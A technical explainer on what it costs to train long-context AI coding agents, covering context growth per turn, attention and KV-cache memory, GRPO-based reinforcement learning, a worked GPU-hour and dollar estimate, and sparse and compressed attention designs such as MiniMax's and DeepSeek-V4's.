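# The cost of training long-context AI agents, and how to reduce it

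## What a long-context agent is and how one is trained

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. A program called the harness carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next action. One action and its result make up a turn. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on turns. Most published measurements come from programming agents, because a project's own tests can check their work.

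Language models process text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The context is all the tokens a model can take into account at once, and the context window is the maximum number it can hold. Context windows now reach a million tokens. There is no agreed length at which an agent counts as "long-context", but an ordinary bug fix takes up tens of thousands of tokens.

### One bug fix, turn by turn

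Suppose an agent needs 64 turns to fix a bug in a Python library. At turn 1 its context holds only the instructions and the bug report. It will probably start by listing every file in the project, as a top-ranked coding agent did in nearly all of the 100 records that Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) inspected in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*. The agent then searches for a function name, opens the matching files one after another, makes an edit and runs the tests. In one of their cases, a bug in the testing tool pytest, the test run at turn 19 returned 1,995 tokens. The agent had no use for 1,714 of them, which mostly listed tests that had passed. Those tokens stayed in the context until the end because nothing is removed by default.

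Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, writes the growth as

$$C_t = C_0 + \sum_{j<t} (o_j + r_j)$$

where $C_t$ is the context at turn $t$, $C_0$ the starting instructions, $o_j$ the tokens the model wrote at turn $j$ and $r_j$ the tokens that came back from the tool. The average bug fix that Xiao and colleagues collected gives these symbols some values. It ran for 40 turns and ended at 48,400 tokens: 4,400 of instructions, 13,700 written by the agent and 30,400 of tool output. That is about 1,100 new tokens per turn, and at the same rate the 64-turn agent finishes with a context of about 75,000.

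The model's total input is much larger, because each call includes the whole conversation so far. Xiao and colleagues put it at 1.0 million tokens for the 40-turn fix. The same arithmetic gives about 2.5 million for 64 turns, which is 2.4 times as many tokens for 1.6 times as many turns.

Sixty-four turns is not unusual for a coding task. In the 600 published coding attempts that Kumar analysed, the median was between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the model and harness. The sample excludes attempts that hit the turn limit. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured 51 turns and 0.91 million tokens per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a minimal harness.

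Tool output accounts for most of the growth: 66–74% in Kumar's sample, about 69% in the average fix above, and around 84% of a turn in preliminary experiments that *The Complexity Trap* (2025) reports for another harness. Studies agree less on which tools produce this output. Wang and colleagues attribute 76.1% of tokens to reading files and directories. Kumar finds that edits produce just over half of all tool output, because the editor echoes the changed part of the file back to the agent. The difference probably comes from the harnesses, because the agent that Wang and colleagues studied worked mainly through plain shell commands, which echo little. The typical tool reply is short (a median of 118–286 tokens in Kumar's data), so a context usually fills through many small additions and an occasional large one.

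### What happens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, or list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector twice. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

For attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so produces a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

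$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. When the agent writes a call to some function at turn 60, the lines that define the function can get a large weight, even if the agent read them at turn 8. But every token forms a pair with every earlier token, so a context twice as long has about four times as many pairs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, treats this quadratic growth as the main obstacle to very long contexts.

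Tokens never attend to later ones, so the keys and values of the first 10,000 tokens stay the same whatever the agent does next. The software can store them in what is called the KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache takes up a lot of memory. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a figure of about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. At that rate, a 75,000-token context takes up about 37 gigabytes, though newer attention designs store far less.

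Running the model has two phases. In prefill, the model processes many input tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values in the cache. The processor's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this phase runs. In decode, the model generates new tokens one at a time, and the processor must fetch the cache from memory again for each one. Decode speed therefore depends mostly on how fast memory can deliver data, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management.

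An agent alternates between prefill and decoding. After the test run at turn 19, the model prefills the 1,995 new tokens and then decodes its next action, a few hundred tokens. If the cache from turn 18 is no longer in memory, the model has to prefill the entire context again. Kumar simulated caching for those 600 attempts and found that 98.6% of input tokens could come from the cache. This is close to a best case, since real servers evict old entries and move requests between machines. Even then, caching removes only part of the work, because each new token still attends to all the stored ones.

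### The training stages

Pre-training comes first. The model gains general knowledge by learning to predict the next token in a large body of text, which for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models, contained 33 trillion tokens. Most of this text comes in short pieces, so the model's context must then be extended. DeepSeek started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in steps to 16,000, 64,000 and one million. It counts this extension as part of pre-training. It also added records of agents at work before pre-training ended. The result is a base model, which is the starting point for agent training. Teams that cannot afford these stages can download an open-weight model and start with agent training.

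The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on examples of agents at work and learns to reproduce their actions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as from the bug report to the submitted fix, and a trajectory is the full record of the reasoning, actions and tool output in that attempt. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) used two larger open-weight models to produce 207,489 trajectories and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on them, at lengths up to 131,072 tokens. The share of problems it solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, rose from 51.6% to 61.7%.

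The examples need not be correct. Only 65,244 of those trajectories ended with the bug fixed. In *SERA*, a project of the Allen Institute for AI, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) found that how strictly they checked the examples made hardly any difference at the scale they tested. Their explanation is that a trajectory teaches a model how to navigate a project and turn a request into code, which a failed attempt can still show.

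The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises on tasks itself and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Shen and colleagues put RL after SFT because a weak model fails nearly every task and so has little success to learn from. They add that a model trained on a teacher's trajectories seldom gets far beyond the teacher, so RL may be the only way to improve it further when no stronger teacher exists.

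Some projects depart from this usual order. SERA stops after SFT. ToRL, which Wolfe describes in *Agentic RL*, gave pre-trained models a code interpreter and went straight to RL on mathematics problems. DeepSeek uses SFT and RL to train a separate specialist model for each field, then merges the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model trains on its own attempts while the specialists score every token.

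### One step of reinforcement learning

Early RL for language models scored a single response to a single prompt. An agent acts many times, and its actions change its environment, which is the software it practises in, including the task, the tools and the check of the result. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets out this difference formally. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for programming agents, describes the situation after $t$ turns as a pair $s_t = (e_t, h_t)$, where $e_t$ is the state of the environment and $h_t$ is the context that the harness has kept. Each rollout needs its own copy of the environment so that one attempt's edits don't change another's files.

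*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the step runs at Amazon. A task consists of a bug report, a fixed version of the project and a set of tests. The trainer starts several rollouts of the same task, which together form a group. When an agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes, applies them to a clean copy of the project in a separate environment and runs the tests there. The test results determine the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

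For each weight update, *SWE-World* (2026) makes 4 attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 128 attempts in total, and allows each attempt up to 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 90 minutes. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reduces the cost of training by limiting attempts to 60 turns and 65,536 tokens, then allows 150 turns and 131,072 tokens when testing the finished agent. The 64-turn bug fix would have exceeded both training limits.

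The trainer now has to turn rewards into a direction for learning. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each reward with the average of its group. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta}$$

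where std is the standard deviation and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With four rollouts and pass-or-fail rewards, the formula gives these values:

| Rollouts that passed | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | – |

If every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing about the task from the compute spent on that group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives larger advantages to tasks with nearly uniform results. In the table, the advantage is 1.73 for a lone success but only 1 for each of two successes.

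The weight update then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. For each token, GRPO takes the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the model being updated and its probability under the model that wrote it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_i\big)$$

averaged over tokens and rollouts, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The clip limits $\rho$ to a narrow band around 1. Once a token in a successful rollout has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, the formula offers no further gain for raising it. Trainers commonly leave tool output out of this calculation, since the model did not write it. The new weights then go to the machines that produce rollouts, and the next step begins.

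GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the 64-turn example, the agent writes about 22,000 tokens, and if the fix passes, the pointless file listing at turn 1 gets as much credit as the edit that solved the problem. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) can assign credit more precisely because it trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going at each token. GRPO doesn't need to train or store a critic, and NVIDIA recommends it as the default for tasks with a checkable result. PPO may be the better choice for long tasks. The developers of the language model GLM-5.2, whom Wolfe quotes, returned to it because compaction, the replacement of old context by a summary, split their long trajectories into varying numbers of pieces, which made them hard to compare within a group.

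### Where the money goes

The most visible expense comes from long sequences, which require more attention computation, more cache memory, and weight updates that process whole trajectories. Each update also needs several rollouts for each of many tasks, and some groups of rollouts for the same task yield no signal. Idle processors add to the expense, because the model can't continue a rollout while its tests run, and a group is incomplete until its slowest rollout ends. Many trainers therefore update the model from finished groups while other rollouts continue. Environments cost money too, because people have to build the tasks and tests, and every running copy takes up processor time and memory, even while it waits for the model's next action.

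## How to estimate the cost of a training run

An estimate starts with the number of arithmetic operations a run needs. Dividing that by the speed each processor achieves during the run gives processor-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars. The number of operations is easy to calculate from the shape of the model, the length of the sequences and the number of attempts. The processors' speed is much harder to predict, and it causes most of the uncertainty in the estimate.

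Take an invented model with this shape:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Active parameters, $N$ | 30 billion |
| Layers, $L$ | 60 |
| Attention width, $d$ | 8,192 |
| Key-value heads | 8, each of dimension 128 |
| Storage per number | 16 bits (2 bytes) |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. A dense model, such as this one, uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 700 billion parameters per token, according to a lecture by Reiner Pope, the head of the chip start-up MatX, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

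Each layer runs attention in several parallel units called heads. The example has 64 heads of dimension 128 for queries, which together give the width of 8,192. Every eight query heads share one head for keys and values. (In the attention formula given earlier, $d$ stood for the dimension of a single head.)

### Compute for one sequence

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. When a model with $N$ active parameters processes a token, it does one multiplication and one addition for each of them, so a forward pass takes about $2N$ FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. Training on a sequence of $n$ tokens therefore takes about $6Nn$ FLOP for the computation that uses the weights.

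Attention adds a second term. In one layer, comparing the query of one token with the key of another takes about $2d$ FLOP, and adding the second token's value to the weighted average takes another $2d$. Each token attends to itself and everything before it, which makes about $n^2/2$ pairs. Over all layers that comes to $2Ldn^2$ FLOP for the forward pass, and three times as much once the backward pass is included:

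$$F_{\text{train}} \approx 6Nn + 6Ldn^2$$

For the example model the formula gives:

| Sequence length (tokens) | FLOP for weights | FLOP for attention | Cost relative to the same tokens in 4,096-token pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 32,768 | 5.9 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 |
| 131,072 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.9 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 17 |

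The two terms are equal at $n = N/(Ld)$, which is about 61,000 tokens here. Many quick estimates include only $6Nn$. That is fine at 4,096 tokens, where attention adds 7%, but at 131,072 tokens it leaves out two thirds of the compute.

Choosing a model with fewer active parameters also saves less when sequences are long. Training on a 131,072-token sequence would still cost 71% as much with 3 billion active parameters as with 30 billion, if the number of layers and attention width stayed the same. Small models usually have fewer layers and narrower attention too, so in practice they save more. The next section covers attention methods that reduce the second term directly.

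### Memory for the cache

The KV cache holds one key and one value for every token, in every layer and every key-value head. Its size per token is

$$2 \times L \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

or $2 \times 60 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 245{,}760$ bytes, about 0.25 MB. As a check, Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers and the same eight heads of dimension 128, for which the formula gives 516 kilobytes. That agrees with the published figure of about 500.

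The cache of a single rollout takes up 32 GB at 131,072 tokens and 258 GB at 1,048,576 tokens. The H100, a widely rented Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), has 80 GB of memory, so a machine with eight of them has 640 GB. The example model's weights take up 60 GB, and the remaining 580 GB can hold 18 rollouts at the full length of 131,072 tokens, or two rollouts of a million tokens. A training step with 512 rollouts would need 29 such machines if all the rollouts reached full length together, and about 15 if they were halfway through on average.

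Tan, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *EARL* when they trained a 72-billion-parameter model to play Connect Four over several turns. With 128 responses and a context of 32,000 tokens, the rollout stage ran out of memory when they split the model over four GPUs, but worked when they split it over eight. The memory needed for weight updates also grows quickly with context length. For a 70-billion-parameter model, *EARL* puts the training batch at about 97 GB for a context of 4,096 tokens and 354 GB for 8,192.

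### Rereading between turns

Suppose the agent takes 64 turns and each adds 2,048 tokens, so that it finishes with a context of 131,072. If the software keeps the KV cache between turns, the model processes each token once. If the software discards the cache, the model has to process 2,048 tokens at turn 1, 4,096 at turn 2 and so on, up to the full 131,072 at the last turn. For $T$ turns of $m$ tokens each, the total is

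$$m + 2m + \dots + Tm = \frac{mT(T+1)}{2}$$

which is $(T+1)/2$ times the length of the final context. For 64 turns that means 4.26 million tokens, or 32.5 times as many. The formula matches real agents fairly well. In the average 40-turn bug fix that Xiao and colleagues recorded, the total input was about 21 times the final context, where the formula gives 20.5.

Rereading increases compute by less than it increases the token count. For the example model, total compute rises about 25 times. Compute for the weights rises 32.5 times, but compute for attention rises only about 22 times, because attention over a context half as long takes a quarter as much compute.

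A high cache hit rate, the share of input tokens that come from the cache, can still leave a lot of unnecessary processing. In this example the best possible hit rate is 96.9%, and at 90% the model would process 3.25 times as many tokens as necessary. To reach the best rate, the system has to keep up to 32 GB per rollout available while a test suite runs and the model is idle.

### The whole run

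The example run makes 1,000 weight updates. Before each update, the model attempts each of 64 tasks eight times, which gives 512 rollouts, four times as many as SWE-World uses. The whole run therefore produces 512,000 rollouts, or 67 billion tokens if every rollout fills the full 131,072 tokens. We also assume that the cache works perfectly.

Each rollout enters one weight update, at $7.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Producing it takes only forward passes, which cost a third as much:

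$$F_{\text{updates}} = 512{,}000 \times (6Nn + 6Ldn^2) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{22}$$

$$F_{\text{rollouts}} = 512{,}000 \times (2Nn + 2Ldn^2) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22}$$

Pre-training the example model on 33 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, would take about $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the weights alone, more than a hundred times the compute of this whole run.

### From FLOP to GPU-hours

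Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, convert compute into money as follows:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, and utilisation is the share of the GPU's peak speed that a job achieves. The paper uses a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, which is the 16-bit speed of the H800, an H100 variant with the same peak. It assumes 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix, without explaining the difference.

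At 30% utilisation for updates and 5% for rollouts, the example run needs 35,600 GPU-hours for updates and 71,200 for rollouts, about 107,000 in total. Rollouts account for a quarter of the FLOP but two thirds of the hours. Average utilisation over the whole run is 13%, which is within Denain and Wu's first range for reinforcement learning but above their second, so the example may be optimistic.

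Supervised fine-tuning takes less compute because the model being trained doesn't have to generate rollouts. If all 207,489 trajectories that Ahmad and colleagues produced were 131,072 tokens long, training the example model on them once would take about 14,400 GPU-hours, not counting the work of generating them.

### Why rollouts use so little of a GPU's speed

Pope's lecture offers a way to check the 5%. A decoding step can't finish before the slower of two jobs does: the arithmetic for the new tokens, and fetching the weights and the KV cache from memory. For $B$ rollouts that decode together, each with a context of $c$ tokens,

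$$\text{time} \ge \max\left(\frac{B\,(2N + 4Ldc)}{\text{peak FLOP per second}},\ \frac{\text{weights} + B\,c\,k}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

where $k$ is the cache size per token and the weights are measured in bytes. Pope omits the attention term $4Ldc$ because it is usually small. In the example it isn't, since it makes up two thirds of the arithmetic at an average context of 65,536 tokens.

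A larger batch reduces the time spent reading weights per token, because the GPU reads them once for all $B$ rollouts. Pope says that serving a model without batching can cost up to a thousand times as much. But each rollout has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the cache reads per token. In the example, generating one token requires reading 16 GB of cache on average. An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.19 milliseconds at full speed. Decoding can therefore use at most about 4% of the GPU's peak arithmetic speed, whatever the batch size. At an average context of 4,096 tokens, the limit would be about 23%.

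Prefill runs much faster per token than decode. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training agents, measured both phases while Qwen3-30B-A3B worked on software tasks from SWE-bench. In the interval shown, decode accounted for 3.32% of the tokens but 73.52% of the time. A token the model wrote therefore took about 80 times as long as one it read.

The share of tokens an agent writes therefore matters a great deal. It was 28% in the average bug fix described earlier. An agent that mostly reads will average more than 4%, but waiting for tools will lower that average, so 5% is a plausible guess for a well-run system.

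### Pricing the GPU-hours

H100 prices in October 2026 depended heavily on how the customer bought. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals at specialist GPU clouds was $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October. The median advertised price that week was $3.53. The example run costs about $293,000 at $2.74 and about $377,000 at $3.53.

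Long contracts have been cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 to $4.50 from 1 October, according to a customer notice quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Denain and Wu's range of $1.50–3.00 therefore looks low for a run that starts now, especially for a team that rents by the hour.

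Old dollar figures need converting before they can be compared with new ones. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at $6.62 per hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026, so the same GPU-hours once cost 2.4 times as much. More recently, rental prices rose 35% for the H100 and 160% for its successor, the H200, between January and the autumn of 2026, according to data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. For current rates, S&P Global Energy now publishes daily price assessments of four Nvidia models. Comparing GPU-hours instead of dollars avoids the conversion, as long as both training runs used the same kind of GPU.

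### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Assumption | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of GPU-hours for rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, at $2.74 | 107,000 | $293,000 | 67% |
| Rollout utilisation 20% | 53,000 | $146,000 | 33% |
| Rollout utilisation 1% | 392,000 | $1,073,000 | 91% |
| Update utilisation 35% | 102,000 | $279,000 | 70% |
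| Update utilisation 15% | 142,000 | $390,000 | 50% |
| 16 rollouts per task | 214,000 | $585,000 | 67% |
| 65,536 tokens per rollout | 35,000 | $96,000 | 67% |
| 262,144 tokens per rollout | 359,000 | $984,000 | 67% |
| 1,048,576 tokens per rollout | 4,934,000 | $13.5 million | 67% |
| $2.35 per GPU-hour | 107,000 | $251,000 | 67% |
| $4.50 per GPU-hour | 107,000 | $481,000 | 67% |

Rollout utilisation and sequence length affect the cost most. Halving the sequence length cuts the cost by two thirds, while making sequences eight times as long multiplies the cost by 46. Raising the utilisation of updates from 30% to 35% would save only 5%.

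The estimate is about $114,000 with favourable values for both utilisations and the price, and $1.9 million with unfavourable values. These are extremes, since we are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about all three. But any single figure quoted before the run starts is still one point in a very wide range.

The example also assumes that every rollout is equally long, which never happens. If each had 48,400 tokens, the average for a bug fix, the run would cost about $62,000 instead of $293,000. When lengths vary, using even the correct average makes the estimate too low, because the compute for attention grows with the square of the length. If half the rollouts had 32,768 tokens and half had 131,072, an estimate based on their average of 81,920 would be 17% too low. It is more accurate to calculate the cost for a few typical lengths and add up the results.

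### Comparison with measured runs

Published measurements consistently show that rollouts take up most of a run, though the methods of counting differ. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, rollouts took 81.8% of the run time. Their share of the cost was higher, because 32 GPUs worked on rollouts and only 8 on weight updates. Rollouts used about 95% of the GPU-hours, counting only the time when each set of GPUs was working. With 16 rollout GPUs instead of 32, the figure would be about 92%.

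Both are well above the two thirds in the example. If rollouts in that experiment also needed a third as many FLOP as the updates, their utilisation was 34 to 54 times lower. With updates at 30% utilisation, rollouts would be below 1%. The same ratios would raise the cost of the example run to between $1.2 million and $1.9 million.

That measurement is probably too pessimistic for a larger run. The experiment used a small model, with so little work per GPU that each one fetched the full weights for only a few rollouts. PEARL also improved on the measured system by up to 27%. Still, this is the closest published measurement to the kind of run in the example, and it suggests that 5% is a target and that a cautious budget should also include a calculation at 1%.

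*SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower share, saying that rollouts can take 70% of the computing resources when responses run to 16,000 tokens. This is close to the example's two thirds, but it is weaker evidence about agents than the SWE-bench measurement because the paper studies logic puzzles and mathematics problems, where the model has no tools to wait for. The paper also gives the figure only as an illustration, and the time breakdown it plots comes from responses of at most 4,000 tokens.

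These papers also help estimate how long a run will take. On 256 GPUs, the example run would take 17 days, or 25 minutes per update. SortedRL reports that one round of rollouts with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15–20 minutes, which is the same order of magnitude. Doubling the number of GPUs would not halve the 17 days. When Zhu and colleagues went from 16 to 24 rollout GPUs, rollout time fell by only 10.3%, so the faster run used more GPU-hours. Later sections explain where the idle time comes from and how to reduce it.

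### What the estimate leaves out

Many training pipelines run extra models over each finished trajectory. In the SortedRL paper's pipeline, a reference model, a reward model and a critic may all score the rollouts in a separate stage. If an extra model is as large as the one being trained, each forward pass over the trajectories would add about 12,000 GPU-hours to the example, or 11%. Training a critic of that size, as PPO does, would add at least another 36,000 GPU-hours, a third of the original total.

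The backward pass can also take more compute than the formula gives. To save memory on long sequences, trainers often discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. In the worst case, this repeats the whole forward pass and adds a third to the compute for updates.

A FLOP count leaves out the time spent moving data. Between rollouts and updates, the system has to send tokens, probabilities and rewards from one set of GPUs to another. When Tan and colleagues trained a model of more than 200 billion parameters on 1,024 GPUs with a context of 32,000 tokens, close to a terabyte of data had to pass through a single controller at each step. The transfer took more than 20 minutes, over a quarter of the step's total time. In a smaller test, they sent one kind of data directly between machines and its transfer was up to 11 times faster, so a better design can avoid much of this delay.

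Tools and environments have their own bill. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, proposes a rough formula for rollouts that adds a cost per tool call to the cost per token. For one agent with $L$ tokens and $T$ tool calls it reduces to

$$C_{\text{rollout}} \approx L\,c_{\text{token}} + T\,c_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $L$ counts tokens, not layers, and a group of eight rollouts multiplies both terms by eight. Zhang offers the formula as a sketch and doesn't measure $c_{\text{tool}}$. With one call per turn, the example run makes 33 million tool calls.

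Renting CPUs to execute those calls is fairly cheap. The Nebius notice lists prices of $0.015 per hour for a virtual CPU core and $0.0045 per hour for a gigabyte of memory. If each rollout uses four cores and 16 GB for half an hour, the whole run costs about $34,000, or 12% of the GPU bill. GPU time spent waiting for the tools is likely to cost more than running them. Formulas based on tokens leave out the work of building the tasks and tests.

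Finally, the estimate covers a single run that succeeds on the first attempt. Experiments, failed runs and synthetic data add to the cost. At the three AI companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research compute.

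## Choosing an attention method that makes long inputs cheaper

If attention required no compute, training the example model on a sequence of 131,072 tokens would take about a third as much compute, and training it on a sequence of 1,048,576 tokens would take about an eighteenth as much. No attention method can cut compute by more than that, because every token still has to pass through the model's weights.

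Rollouts may speed up more, because decoding speed depends mainly on how much cache the processor reads for each new token. An attention method can reduce these reads, the size of the cache, or the number of comparisons between tokens, but few methods reduce all three equally. Teams that start from an open-weight model mostly keep its attention method, so for them choosing the method is part of choosing a base model.

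### Full attention with fewer key-value heads

The example model already uses the most common memory-saving method, grouped-query attention (GQA), in which its 64 query heads share eight key-value heads. If each query head had its own key-value head, the cache for a million-token rollout would take 2,062 GB instead of 258 GB. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) goes further by storing one short vector per token, which all heads share.

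Both methods still use full attention. Every token can draw directly on any earlier token, so no shortcut can make the model miss a detail. But neither method reduces the number of comparisons, so compute still grows with the square of the input's length.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention computes the weighted average over a small selection of earlier tokens. The difficulty is finding the right tokens with little computation. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) divides existing methods into those that select blocks of neighbouring tokens, those that select single tokens, and those that give each head its own pattern. Selecting single tokens is most precise, but GPUs process blocks more efficiently.

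*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a block method that the company MiniMax uses in its open-weight model M3. For each new token, a small "index branch" scores all earlier tokens, and each block of 128 tokens is assigned the highest score among its tokens. Each key-value head then selects 16 blocks, always including the one with the current token. The layer runs ordinary attention over those blocks, so it reads at most 2,048 tokens per head, however long the context is.

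The selection is all-or-nothing, so the normal training signal can't pass through it. MiniMax therefore trains the index branch to imitate the attention weights that the main branch computes on the selected blocks.

For one layer and a sequence of $n$ tokens, the forward pass takes

$$F_{\text{full}} = 2 H_q d_h n^2, \qquad F_{\text{sparse}} = \underbrace{H_{kv}\, d_{\text{idx}}\, n^2}_{\text{scoring}} + \underbrace{4 H_q d_h \cdot 2{,}048\, n}_{\text{reading}}$$

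where $H_q$ and $H_{kv}$ are the numbers of query heads and key-value heads, and $d_h$ and $d_{\text{idx}}$ are the dimensions of an attention head and an index head. Reading now grows in proportion to length, but scoring still grows with its square.

Lai and colleagues report 28.4 times less attention compute than with GQA at a context of one million tokens. The formula gives exactly this number for 64 query heads, four key-value heads and a dimension of 128 throughout. The example model has eight key-value heads, so it would do twice as much scoring, and its attention compute would fall by a factor of 15. Scoring would then make up 94% of the remaining attention compute. At 131,072 tokens, attention compute would fall by a factor of 11, and total compute for a training sequence, including the weights, by 62%.

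At one million tokens, the measured speedups on H800 GPUs are 14.2 times for prefill and 7.6 times for decode, both smaller than 28.4. Part of the gap in decoding probably comes from memory. Sparse attention has to keep the whole cache, because any block could become relevant later. In the example model at an average context of 65,536 tokens, cache reads per new token would fall about 11-fold, from 16 GB to 1.5 GB. But an eight-GPU machine would still have room for only about 34 rollouts at that length, so each rollout's share of reading the weights would be 1.8 GB. Including that share, total reads would fall only about fivefold.

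### Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 makes the cache itself smaller by merging tokens. V4-Pro has 61 layers, and after the first two, they alternate between Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) and Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA).

A CSA layer works in four steps:

1. It merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry, using a weighted average with learned weights. Each entry also draws on the 4 tokens before, so neighbouring entries overlap.
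2. An indexer scores every entry for the new token. It has 64 small heads, and the score of entry $s$ for token $t$ is $I_{t,s} = \sum_h w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,h} \cdot K_s)$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights $w_{t,h}$ determine how much each head counts.
3. The layer keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores.
4. The token's 128 query heads attend to those entries and to the latest 128 tokens in uncompressed form.

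The uncompressed window lets each token attend to recent tokens individually. It is needed because a token can't use the merged entry it belongs to, which may include later tokens. Recent tokens also tend to matter most.

An HCA layer merges 128 tokens into each entry. This leaves so few entries that the layer needs no indexer and reads all of them, along with the same 128-token window. The table gives the number of entries for one new token, without the window:

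| Context (tokens) | Scored in a CSA layer | Read in a CSA layer | Read in an HCA layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 131,072 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 1,024 | 8,192 |

In a CSA layer, the compute for reading stops growing once the context reaches 4,096 tokens, but the compute for scoring keeps growing. Scoring one entry takes about 16,000 FLOP and reading one takes about 262,000. At 1,048,576 tokens, a CSA layer uses 4.3 billion FLOP per token for scoring and 0.3 billion for reading, while an HCA layer uses 2.2 billion for reading. Full attention with the same heads would need 275 billion. Doubling the context would double both the scoring and the HCA reading for each token, so compute over a whole sequence still grows with the square of its length, but it is much lower than with full attention.

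*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, at one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOPs per generated token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs. The reduction compared with full attention is larger than these percentages suggest, because V3.2 already had sparse attention and has fewer active parameters (37 billion, against V4-Pro's 49 billion).

Both estimates are for inference. The FLOP figure covers one forward step at the maximum context and gives low-precision operations less weight. The cost of training also includes backward passes, many shorter sequences and time spent waiting for tools, so it won't fall to 27%.

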